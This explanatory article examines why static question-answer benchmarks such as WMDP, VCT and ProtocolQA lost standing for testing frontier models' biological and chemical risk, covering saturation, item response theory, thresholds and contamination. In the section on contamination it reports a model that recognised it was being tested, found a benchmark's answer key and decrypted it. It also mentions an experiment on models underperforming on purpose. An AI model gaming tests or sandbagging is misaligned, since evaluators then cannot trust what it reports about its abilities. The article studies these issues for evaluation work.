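# Why static question-answer benchmarks lost standing in testing frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities

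## What are static question-answer tests, and how were they used to judge danger?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do severe harm, for instance by making a biological or chemical weapon or by breaking into computer systems. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these evaluations on their frontier models, the most capable models of the day, and report the results at release in a document called a system card or model card. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. In 2023 and 2024, much of the evidence came from static question-answer tests (static tests for short), which are fixed sets of questions or prompts. The model answers each one in a single turn, and a grader marks the answers automatically or against a rubric.

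These tests have gradually lost standing since 2024. Strong models reached top scores on many of them, and some answers may have leaked into training data or been guessed. Critics also objected that a high score did not show that a person could do harm with the model, and that single questions could not show what a model does with tools. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the latest model cards of eight developers in June 2025. Automatically graded question sets still made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

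### Three formats

A single-choice question about bread might describe a loaf with a dense, gummy crumb and offer four explanations, one of them right. A multiple-response question might pair the same description with five statements, and the model would get credit only for selecting every true statement and no false one. In an open-answer question, the model would have to explain what went wrong and what to change, and a person or another model would grade the reply against a rubric that lists what a good answer contains.

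The question format determines how much a model can score by guessing. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing scores 25% on average by guessing. If it knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 60% means it knows about 47% of the answers. When a question has five true-or-false statements and gives credit only if all five answers are correct, guessing succeeds with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

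Multiple-response questions heavily penalize partial knowledge, though. A specialist who judges each statement correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors, gets every statement right on only 59% of five-statement questions and 35% of ten-statement questions. So someone who knows the subject well can score 30% on multiple-response questions, a score that would be barely better than chance on four-option questions.

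Guessing adds almost nothing to scores on open-answer questions, but those scores depend on the grader. For a set of long-form biology questions in the *o1 system card* (2024), which covers a reasoning model released that year, OpenAI used one of its own models to grade the answers, compared the grades with those of a biosecurity expert, and adjusted the rubric where they disagreed. On a set of virology questions that exists in all three formats, Ho and Berg noticed that multiple-response questions were harder for models than single-choice or even open-answer ones.

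### Why evaluators chose questions

Other kinds of test existed from the start, including agentic tasks, in which the model acts over many steps with tools such as a command line, code or web search. OpenAI tested o1's hacking ability this way, using "capture the flag" puzzles in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt and 12 attempts per puzzle, and it solved 13% of the professional-level puzzles.

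In expert red-teaming, specialists talk with the model to see how much dangerous help they can get from it. For o1, nine specialists in radiological and nuclear matters held 42 conversations, and OpenAI rated each conversation for risk. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the model, and the difference is the uplift. Anthropic ran a text-based uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, comparing people who used the model with people who had only the internet. A more demanding kind of trial takes place in a wet lab, where people do physical biological or chemical work.

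All of these cost more than questions, and most of the cost has to be paid again for every new model. Comparing o1's answers with experts' answers took 46 biology experts and thousands of judgements. Most of the cost of a question set is paid only once. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) spent over $200,000 on the 3,668 questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, or about $55 each, and anyone could run the set on any model for little more than the cost of generating the answers.

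Evaluators could also give the same questions to next year's model or to a competitor's. Ho and Berg thought question sets were the only kind of evaluation that made it easy to compare scores over time and across companies. With Anthropic's private uplift trial, for example, they could not say how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done. They also valued published sets because outsiders can read sample questions and judge what the score measures.

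There was also political demand. A 2023 White House executive order called for investigating whether AI could help people develop biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. Li and colleagues complained that existing evaluations were private, manual and limited to a few routes to harm. In announcing *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety similarly said that governments, companies and researchers had lacked a good dataset for such evaluations.

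### How the main question sets were built

The resulting set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), appeared in March 2024. Each question has four options and one correct answer. There are 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a later paper that uses the set. Academics and consultants first drew up threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and then wrote questions on the knowledge those steps require. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

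A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so the team asked about knowledge that leads to those facts, is closely related to them, or forms part of them. An exam on burglary written this way would ask how a pin-tumbler lock works but not how to open a particular safe.

Li and colleagues also built the question set as a target for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. This purpose shaped the set at least as much as measuring danger did. With CUT, the unlearning method they announced at launch, the biology score of a small open model named Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

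They also checked whether WMDP could stand in for more hazardous material. During writing, they had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two open models scored about the same on those as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. That is fair evidence that the public questions track more hazardous knowledge, though it comes from two fairly small models. It doesn't show whether anyone could act on the knowledge, because it only compares one set of questions with another.

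The research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark) in 2024 to measure how useful a model is as a biology research assistant, not how dangerous it is. *K-Bench* (2026) summarises it as covering literature reasoning, protocol comprehension, sequence manipulation and figure interpretation. Its ProtocolQA section mattered most for safety testing. Each question gives the model a published laboratory protocol with a serious error inserted, describes the disappointing result and asks how to fix the procedure. Several later benchmarks copied this design, including BioLP-bench. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) groups BioLP-bench with ProtocolQA because both plant a critical mistake and ask for the step responsible.

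OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a biological weapon is a lack of wet-lab skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing and seldom write down. Developers borrowed ProtocolQA because it tests part of that skill, namely whether a model can find the fault in a failed experiment.

OpenAI rewrote 108 of the single-choice questions as short-answer ones to make them harder and more realistic. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* reports that on the original format, experts with access to Google scored about 79% and o1-preview, the early release of o1, scored 81%. On the short-answer version, 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience had a median score of 42%, and OpenAI reported that o1 and o1-preview both scored below that. The two expert scores came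 from different groups, so the change in format may not explain the whole gap. Still, o1-preview appeared to match specialists on the original format but not on the short-answer version.

Both WMDP and LAB-Bench are public. To get questions that no model could have seen, OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. Together they wrote 60 single-choice questions with four options each and never published them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the tacit-knowledge questions should be obscure to anyone outside the field, and finding an answer may mean tracking down a paper's authors. Only people who have tried the protocol should know the answers to the troubleshooting questions.

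The set is small, so its scores are imprecise. Each question is worth 1.7 points, and by the usual formula for sampling error, a model with a true rate of 80% will score between about 70% and 90% in 95% of cases.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) came closest to being a static test built specifically to measure danger. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, published it in 2025. Virologists who had or were pursuing PhDs wrote and reviewed its 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory scenario in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must select all the true statements and no others. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

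SecureBio gave the questions to 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, with internet access. Before publication, OpenAI had run 350 of SecureBio's virology questions in single-choice form, and o1 scored 59%. In June 2025, the best score on the multiple-response version was 43.8%, by o3, a newer and stronger model. The two question sets are not identical, but the drop gives an idea of how much the stricter format lowers scores.

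Ho and Berg judged VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. They reasoned that VCT tests tacit knowledge relevant to work with animal viruses, while LAB-Bench relies on general published biology and WMDP on textbook-like facts.

### From a score to a decision

Testers have to account for refusals before they can interpret a score. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model gets no credit for a question it declines, even if it knows the answer. Testers can test a version without that training or calculate a refusal-adjusted score. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives a deliberately high estimate, while other evaluators leave refused questions out of the count. The adjustment can move a model past the score at which OpenAI becomes concerned, which is 80% on the 60 Gryphon questions. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's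 flagship model of September 2026, scored 63% on them as graded and 90% after adjustment.

That 80% is an indicative threshold, a score above which the evaluator treats a model as possibly dangerous. OpenAI derives such thresholds from an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions. For VCT, the 78th percentile of scores among SecureBio's experts was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as an estimate of the 80th percentile. For the short-answer ProtocolQA, OpenAI used 54%, the 80th percentile of its own experts' scores.

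OpenAI based the Gryphon threshold on a consensus baseline, which takes the most common expert answer to each question. These answers were right 80% of the time, while the median expert scored only 57%. A group's most common answer is usually more accurate than a typical member's because individual mistakes cancel out. In 2024, o1 and its sibling models all beat 57% and none beat 80%, so whether they had reached expert level depended on which baseline was used.

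These thresholds show how a model compares with specialists. They are not based on any measurement of how much more harm becomes possible at 31% than at 30%, so OpenAI is right to call them indicative. Outsiders also could not always see the thresholds. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no clear ones for individual tests in the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

The company then classifies the model under its safety framework, a policy that sorts models into levels of danger and ties safeguards to those levels. In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. When a score reached or approached a threshold, an internal Safety Advisory Group examined the data further before deciding the level.

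OpenAI rated o1 Medium for chemical and biological threats because it could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. OpenAI gave no higher rating because novices would still lack hands-on laboratory skills, which it thought the model could not replace. Static tests were only part of the evidence. Six biology experts also worked with o1 for a week, and specialists from the firm Signature Science rated 34 attempts to design weapons with it, 22 as Medium and 12 as Low.

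The rating then determined how OpenAI handled the model. For o1 and its predecessor, both rated Medium, the company reported filtering training data, adopting new refusal policies, using classifiers to block unsafe use, monitoring accounts and investing more in security.

The High level matters more because a model that reaches it could help people who are not already experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) defines this level in biology as providing "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" that lets them create known biological threats. "Counterfactual" here means beyond what they could manage with existing resources. OpenAI uses four tests for this level, all of them static. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the thresholds on three, and OpenAI classified it as High as a precaution, adding that wet-lab studies might change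 the conclusion.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic had made a similar precautionary decision in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It designed these for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons such as pandemic pathogens. Anthropic did not claim that the model had this ability, but applied the protections because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It had been able to rule them out for every earlier model.

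Static tests are much better suited to showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability (ruling it out) than to showing that the model has it (ruling it in). A model that lacks the knowledge needed to make a weapon cannot give much help with one. That knowledge is not enough, however. Li and colleagues noted that a model with a high score on their benchmark may still lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The user may also lack skill, materials or a laboratory. Ho and Berg likewise concluded that poor performance on biology benchmarks is a good sign, while strong performance is "highly ambiguous".

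Wallace and colleagues made the same argument about simulated computer networks that a model must attack. They wrote that success there did not guarantee that a model had reached the High level, but failure strongly indicated that it lacked skills it would need.

An evaluator can rely on a low score only if the model has shown what it can do and the score is low by a sensible standard. OpenAI warned that its results were a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* questioned the standard used for ProtocolQA. The experts had internet access, but it was unclear whether o1-preview did, so a model that tied with them might have beaten them if it had a web browser or a novice to check its answers. A tie therefore could not support the claim that the model offered novices no meaningful help.

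An invented example shows the asymmetry between low and high scores. Suppose one model in ten would be dangerous in a novice's hands. A dangerous model scores above the threshold 95% of the time, because the test covers knowledge that the harm requires, and a harmless model does so 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a score below the threshold lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 0.7%, which comes close to ruling out danger. A score above it raises the probability only to about 35%.

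If models in general learn enough biology that harmless ones also pass 90% of the time, a high score leaves the probability almost unchanged, at 10.5%. A low score still lowers it, but only to about 5%, and few models will get one.

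## Why did the scores stop separating one model from the next?

When nearly every new model scores high enough to pass a test, the scores also stop showing which of two models is stronger. This is called saturation. The word suggests scores close to 100%, but OpenAI used it in 2026 for a test on which its best model gets about half the answers wrong, and Anthropic used it in 2025 for a test on which no model had scored above 43.8%. Whether that makes sense depends on how much evaluators can learn about a model from a single question.

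### How much one question can reveal

Item response theory is a method from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests. It treats every answer as a chance event that depends on both the test taker and the question. In a common version of the theory, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With a = 1, a model one unit above that has a 73% chance, a model three units above has 95%, and a model four units above has 98%. (A fuller version adds a floor for lucky guesses.)

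Suppose a test has 60 questions of equal difficulty. A model that improves from zero to one unit above that difficulty gets about 14 more answers right. A model that improves from three units to four gets fewer than two more right. Both models have improved by the same amount, but in the second case a couple of unlucky answers would hide the improvement.

The theory has a measure for this, called the information in a question. It is the square of the rate at which P changes as ability rises, aP(1 − P), divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, P(1 − P). The result is a²P(1 − P). When a = 1, it peaks at 0.25 at P = 0.5 and falls to about 0.05, a fifth as much, at P = 0.95.

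The information from each question adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total. Sixty questions that a model gets right half the time give a standard error of 0.26. If the model gets sixty questions right 95% of the time, the standard error is 0.59, and an evaluator would need about 316 such questions to reduce it to 0.26.

The formula is symmetric, so a question that models get right 5% of the time is as uninformative as one they get right 95% of the time. Evaluators therefore can't avoid saturation by writing the hardest questions they can think of. Questions have to be close in difficulty to what current models can answer, and that level keeps rising.

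Knowing more does not help a model answer a question that is ambiguous or has the wrong answer in its key. Such a question's discrimination, a, is close to zero, so the question carries almost no information at any score. A question set could therefore stop separating models at 50% if strong models already answer all the sound questions correctly and the rest are flawed in these ways.

Evaluators can use many models' answers to many questions to estimate each model's ability together with each question's difficulty and discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* made these estimates for 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and reported predicting model performance from 1–3% of the questions. Most questions in those sets apparently repeat what a few others already show, so the size of a set is a poor guide to how finely it measures.

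### The public sets fill up

By June 2025, the best models had nearly reached the maximum score on most public biology benchmarks. Ho and Berg plotted scores over time on eleven of these benchmarks, including parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts. Two years later, the best models clearly beat the experts and were approaching a perfect score on most of the eleven. Of the three public tests developers used most often, LAB-Bench, WMDP and VCT, only VCT was not largely saturated.

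Later WMDP figures are consistent with this pattern. In September 2026, OpenAI used 400 WMDP questions in an experiment on whether models can underperform on purpose. It reported a single figure, 84.8%, for the normal accuracy of both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers relied heavily on such sets, although the shares that Ho and Berg reported come from small counts. Such sets made up four of the ten biological tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (40%), two of the four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (50%), and four of the five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (80%). Of the other five developers, Meta said only that it had done some testing, including red-teaming, and xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they had tested for biological risk.

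Evaluators also lost the easy comparison across companies that Ho and Berg valued in question sets, because most of the sets on which several companies published scores were saturated. Ho and Berg suspected that developers kept running the old sets partly because it is easier than writing new ones.

Ho and Berg also disagreed with Anthropic about VCT. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described the test as saturated because models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score was 43.8%. For that to be the ceiling, more than half the questions would have to be faulty, which they found implausible given how carefully SecureBio had reviewed them. They were right that models can pass the experts without reaching a test's ceiling. Such a test can still be useful for measuring whether a model beats last year's, even if it is useless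 for comparing models with specialists.

A benchmark with a high average score may still contain some useful questions. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND combined item response theory with a taxonomy for interpreting what the tasks measure, to find out what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. Many tasks no longer gave any information, but some still separated models. Models' recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that the team "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks".

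An average can hide gains of this kind. Suppose models answer 98% of the 80 easy questions in a set of 100, and a new model raises the success rate on the 20 hard ones from 20% to 50%. The total rises only from 82% to 88%, although the new model answers two and a half times as many of the hard questions. Evaluators therefore have good reason to report scores on the questions that still separate models instead of discarding whole sets. The RAND team judged those hard tasks to be relevant, but the statistics can't confirm this because they only show which questions separate models.

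### Eighteen months of virology scores

VCT scores kept rising after Ho and Berg wrote. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a SecureBio researcher (Cai, 2025), starts from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that matched the median virologist in the virologist's own narrow field. The forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% and, in SecureBio's comparison, beat 94% of the virologists on questions from their specialties. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks these scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%.

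In April 2026, SecureBio measured a score of 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. That was higher than the score of every expert who had taken the test, a result only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached before. OpenAI reported 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol that summer and 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

The last of these gains is about a quarter of a point, or one question in 322. The two scores may not be comparable, because OpenAI described the set as 350 questions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 322 for Astra. SecureBio's tests showed a larger gain, from 53.5% for its best GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 57.8% for Astra. But SecureBio's figure for Astra leaves out questions the model refused, while OpenAI's 55.78% gives no credit for them, and Astra refused more than earlier models on some of OpenAI's tests. So whether Astra appears better than its predecessor at virology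 troubleshooting depends on who ran the test and how they scored refusals.

SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's score as 52.0%, with a margin of ±0.3 points, after averaging at least ten runs of the test. That margin reflects the randomness in the model's answers, but not how much the score might change with a different set of 322 questions. By the usual formula, that second uncertainty is about five points either way. It matters less when two models answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set is hard for both, but a gap of one question is still not evidence that either model is better.

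By then, VCT had become saturated as a comparison with human experts. A model that scores 52% and one that scores 58% both rank above all of SecureBio's virologists, so ranking them against the virologists can't separate them. Accuracy scores still have room to rise, since models get nearly half the questions wrong, but they have moved slowly since GPT-5.6 Sol.

SecureBio had already started to build other tests, and its *2025 in Review* describes three non-public sets. One covers standard molecular biology methods, another covers work on particular human pathogens, and World-Class Bio covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.5 scored between 53% and 65% on the three sets and beat every expert except one, who had answered only two World-Class Bio questions, both in their own field.

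World-Class Bio seemed to have the most room left to separate models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5 and the largest improvement on any of the four knowledge sets. That puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%, but SecureBio had measured 53.2% for its pre-release version in April, so a different model version or test setup evidently moved the score by around six points. Astra, a newer model, then scored 61.6% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. With only 96 questions, that six-point drop could be chance, but the test still ranked the newer model below the older one, even though the older one had missed about a third of the questions.

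Writing harder questions gets more difficult once models outperform experts, because experts have to write the questions and agree on the answers. Cai said that tests beyond human expert performance would need new tools. Ho and Berg noted that some VCT questions were already so specialised that they were near the limits of what experts agree on. If two qualified virologists disagree about which statements are true, knowing as much as either of them does little to raise a model's score, so the question does little to separate stronger models from weaker ones.

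OpenAI also changed its baseline for VCT in this period. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, used a "median domain expert baseline" of 22.1%, a figure SecureBio reported as the mean. The GPT-5.6 card used 31%, the estimated 80th percentile of the same experts. Every model in both cards beat the baseline in use at the time, so the change did not alter any result, but it made the models' lead look smaller. GPT-5.5's score of 52.0% is 2.4 times the old baseline and 1.7 times the new one.

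There is a good argument for the higher figure, since OpenAI already used the 80th percentile elsewhere and beating the average specialist is a weak standard for expert-level skill. But a model that scored 25% would have been above the baseline in April and below the threshold in July, so readers comparing the cards have to check which standard each one applies. ProtocolQA has the same problem. Its threshold stayed at 54%, but OpenAI called that figure the "consensus expert baseline" in the April card and the 80th percentile, which is a different statistic, in the later cards.

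### OpenAI's four wet-lab sets

OpenAI uses VCT, short-answer ProtocolQA, the Gryphon questions and TroubleshootingBench as static tests for its High level in biology. It built TroubleshootingBench to avoid two weaknesses of ProtocolQA, which relies on published protocols and asks models to find errors that are obvious.

For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote protocols that they had used in the lab. If they had adapted one from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They wrote three questions for each of the 52 protocols. Each question included a subtle or realistic mistake and a description of the failed result. Twelve other scientists with PhDs took the test, and their 80th percentile score was 36.4%.

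| Question set | Questions | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 (350 for Sol) | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, short-answer | 108 | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | at most 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

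OpenAI is considering retiring the Gryphon set and TroubleshootingBench because it thinks they may be saturated. It has already retired its older hacking tests and replaced some of its refusal tests for the same reason.

On the Gryphon questions, OpenAI found that the best score in the GPT-5.6 family was 84.1%, counting refusals as correct. That was below GPT-5.5's score, and it came from GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model than GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also scored below GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI suggested that both tests were saturated and that the differences were noise.

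For the Gryphon set this is convincing. GPT-5.4 had scored 83.8% by the same method, and with 60 questions the sampling error at that level is about nine points either way. When a smaller model beats the larger one in its family and both score below an older model, the differences are mostly chance. Astra's 90% does not change this, because OpenAI attributes such jumps mostly to its safety training, which led the model to decline more questions.

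TroubleshootingBench is harder to explain, because a model that scores 48% still gets about half the questions wrong. Perhaps many of the remaining questions do little to separate stronger models from weaker ones. The scientist who wrote a question knows which mistake caused the failure, but several mistakes might produce the same result, so a model could give a reasonable answer that doesn't match the rubric. Experts' low scores are consistent with this explanation, but they are also consistent with the questions being sound and very hard.

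The other possibility is that recent models are about equally good at troubleshooting, in which case the test is working properly and OpenAI would be retiring it for measuring them accurately. Models' answers to individual questions could help settle this. A hard question is sound and worth keeping if, across a wide range of models, better models are more likely to get it right, and bad if success on it is unrelated to a model's ability elsewhere.

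There is some evidence that the models really were close together, at least between some releases. On a set of biochemistry problems in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, no model came near the maximum score. GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 31.0%, far short of the 30% jump that OpenAI had decided in advance would prompt further investigation. GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with more computing power per answer, scored 39.3%, so the extra computing made more difference than the new release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, also tested GPT-5.5 and found no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security over a version of GPT-5 without refusal training.

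However, SecureBio did find a clear difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on longer tasks, in which the models had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. Astra recovered 83% of the original performance and Sol recovered 69%. There were only six tasks, and the skill involved is closer to software engineering than to laboratory troubleshooting. But the result shows that two models can score nearly the same on VCT and TroubleshootingBench and differ elsewhere in biology.

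### The set that models still fail

Short-answer ProtocolQA is the best evidence that models have not saturated static tests. Astra scored 41.36%, well below the 54% threshold and slightly below the median expert's 42%. Refusals explain little of this, since counting them all as correct raises the score only to 45.37%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also fell short of the threshold. The gap that appeared when OpenAI rewrote the questions in short-answer form has not closed in nearly two years.

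Short-answer ProtocolQA isn't saturated, but it doesn't separate the newest models any better than the other sets do. Sol and Astra are about two points apart, or roughly two questions, and the older model is ahead. The sampling error on 108 questions is about nine points either way, which is too large to rank the two models.

Models that beat most experts on TroubleshootingBench should also do well on ProtocolQA, but they fail it. ProtocolQA should be easier because it uses well-known published procedures with what OpenAI calls "egregious errors", while TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished procedures with subtle ones.

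Differences between the expert groups may be part of the explanation. OpenAI based the ProtocolQA threshold on 19 scientists and the TroubleshootingBench threshold on a separate group of 12. With 12 people, the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-best scores, so one stronger or weaker participant could move it by several points. But different experts can't explain why Astra's absolute score is lower on ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA's rubric might be stricter, or its questions might depend on details that are hard to infer from a short description.

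A low score on ProtocolQA is less reassuring than it seems. Ho and Berg doubted that errors planted in public protocols resemble the errors people actually make. They also pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol, and so would not need a model to find the planted error.

### Did the tests simply do their job?

One could object that the saturated tests served their purpose. Evaluators set thresholds to notice when models became dangerous, and the models then crossed them. OpenAI treated its models as High capability and added safeguards, and Anthropic brought in its ASL-3 protections.

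SecureBio wrote VCT's questions so that people could not easily find the answers online, and chose topics that matter in practical virology. Ho and Berg, who are generally sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice tests, thought that models beating experts on VCT gave special credibility to the claim that models could help amateurs.

The other sets fit the objection less well. OpenAI was still rating its models Medium when o1-preview matched experts on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA but not on the short-answer version. If reaching expert level had meant crossing the line, whether the model crossed it would not have depended on the question format. In 2026, OpenAI's models score above the threshold on three of its four sets, but not on ProtocolQA. If a model had to be able to troubleshoot published protocols to help a novice, the ProtocolQA result would be enough to rule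 out the High level. OpenAI instead treats the three high scores as a reason for caution, which is sensible but means that it doesn't regard any single threshold as the line.

So the objection is right about the decision to add safeguards. Once a developer can't rule out that a model would help novices, more precise scores on the same questions are unlikely to change what it should do. But the developer still has to judge later models. OpenAI's next level, Critical, concerns help for experts who want to create new threats, and a model that beats every virologist on VCT could be close to that level or far from it. OpenAI used four other tests to judge Astra against that level. In these tests, models predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra was below the threshold on all four.

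## Can the scores be trusted as measures of knowledge?

A saturated test can still show what a single model knows, as long as the score reflects knowledge, which it may not. A model will score too high if it has seen the answers or can guess them from the wording of the options, and too low if the answer key is wrong or it declines to answer.

### Leaked questions and answers

Contamination means that test questions or answers appear in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the test. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, so a question set posted online, as WMDP and LAB-Bench are, can end up in the training data of any later model. Copies also spread when researchers quote the questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether developers can keep a model ignorant of biological threats by filtering its training data,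 includes at least nine WMDP questions with the answers.

WMDP's biology questions are a sample of a far larger subject, and evaluators use the score to estimate how much of that subject a model knows. A model that has memorised the answers knows those facts but may know little of the rest.

To help detect contamination, a benchmark's makers can put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then search for the string and remove any document that contains it before training. If a finished model can complete the string from its first few characters, it almost certainly trained on the files. The method misses questions copied without the string, including those quoted in papers.

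A held-out set can catch these cases too. FutureHouse released 80% of LAB-Bench and kept the other 20% private to watch for contamination. If the split is random, a model that has seen neither part should score about the same on both. The private part has to be fairly large, however. With 108 public questions and 27 private ones, a model that gets about 60% right could easily show a ten-point gap by chance. The gap would have to be about 21 points to be significant at the usual 95% level.

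If the makers held back no questions, evaluators can write new ones of the same kind and compare the scores, but it is hard to make sure the new questions are equally difficult. OpenAI did something similar for a hacking test, using vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data cutoff.

Leaks during a test are easier to find because evaluators can read a record of the pages the model opened. The best-documented case involves BrowseComp, a general test of whether a model can find obscure information on the web. According to *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026), a blog post quoting Anthropic's account, answers to such tests leak through academic papers, blog posts and software discussion pages, and models come across them in search results.

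Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally reported a BrowseComp score of 86.81% with several agents working together. A month later, Anthropic ran an improved detection program, which flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and ran those questions again. The model still got eight of the 11 right, and the score fell to 86.57%. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so the three wrong answers account for the 0.24-point drop.

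These leaks barely changed the score, and in most of the flagged cases the model could find the answer without them. For its best single-agent run, Anthropic flagged three more answers and marked them all wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. That was probably too strict, since most of the flagged answers in the other run were still correct after a rerun.

However, the corrections cover only leaks that the program detected. In two cases, the model guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, then searched for the answer key and decrypted it. BrowseComp's answer key was encrypted, but The Decoder reports that the password was in publicly available code.

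Most of this evidence comes from general tests. Besides the BrowseComp case, Anthropic lowered a score on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic exam, from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more cases of cheating. The UK AI Security Institute warned that contamination might have inflated its estimate of Astra's mathematical ability. OpenAI also suspects that contamination inflated Astra's perfect score on a hazard test, a benchmark of known software vulnerabilities.

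The main reason to suspect that WMDP and LAB-Bench questions have leaked into training data is that the questions are public and developers have kept using them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives a new model's score on WMDP's chemistry questions. Evaluators have good reason to distrust a small gain on these benchmarks, but they can't tell from public availability and continued use how much leakage has raised any model's score.

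Evaluators can reduce the risk of contamination by never publishing their questions, but then outsiders can't check them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found no example questions in any of them. One of Anthropic's tests was a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Reed and colleagues acknowledged developers' concern about contamination but argued that publishing one example would help outsiders while keeping many of the benefits of a private set.

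### Guessable answers

Question writers tend to make the right answer longer and more carefully worded than the wrong ones. A question about why a loaf came out dense might offer "stale flour", "a cold kitchen", "too much salt" and "too short a rise, which leaves too little gas in the dough to open up the crumb". Someone who has never baked would probably choose the last option.

O'Brien and colleagues checked whether models could answer the biology questions in WMDP through test-taking skill rather than knowledge. Always choosing the longest option gives the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They then showed three language models the four options without the question, and the models chose the right answer 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%).

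If the three models had succeeded independently, all three would have been right on only about 179 questions. The actual number is more than twice that, so something in those options must point different models to the same answer. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because the model that did best, Llama 3.3, reportedly had training data that ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

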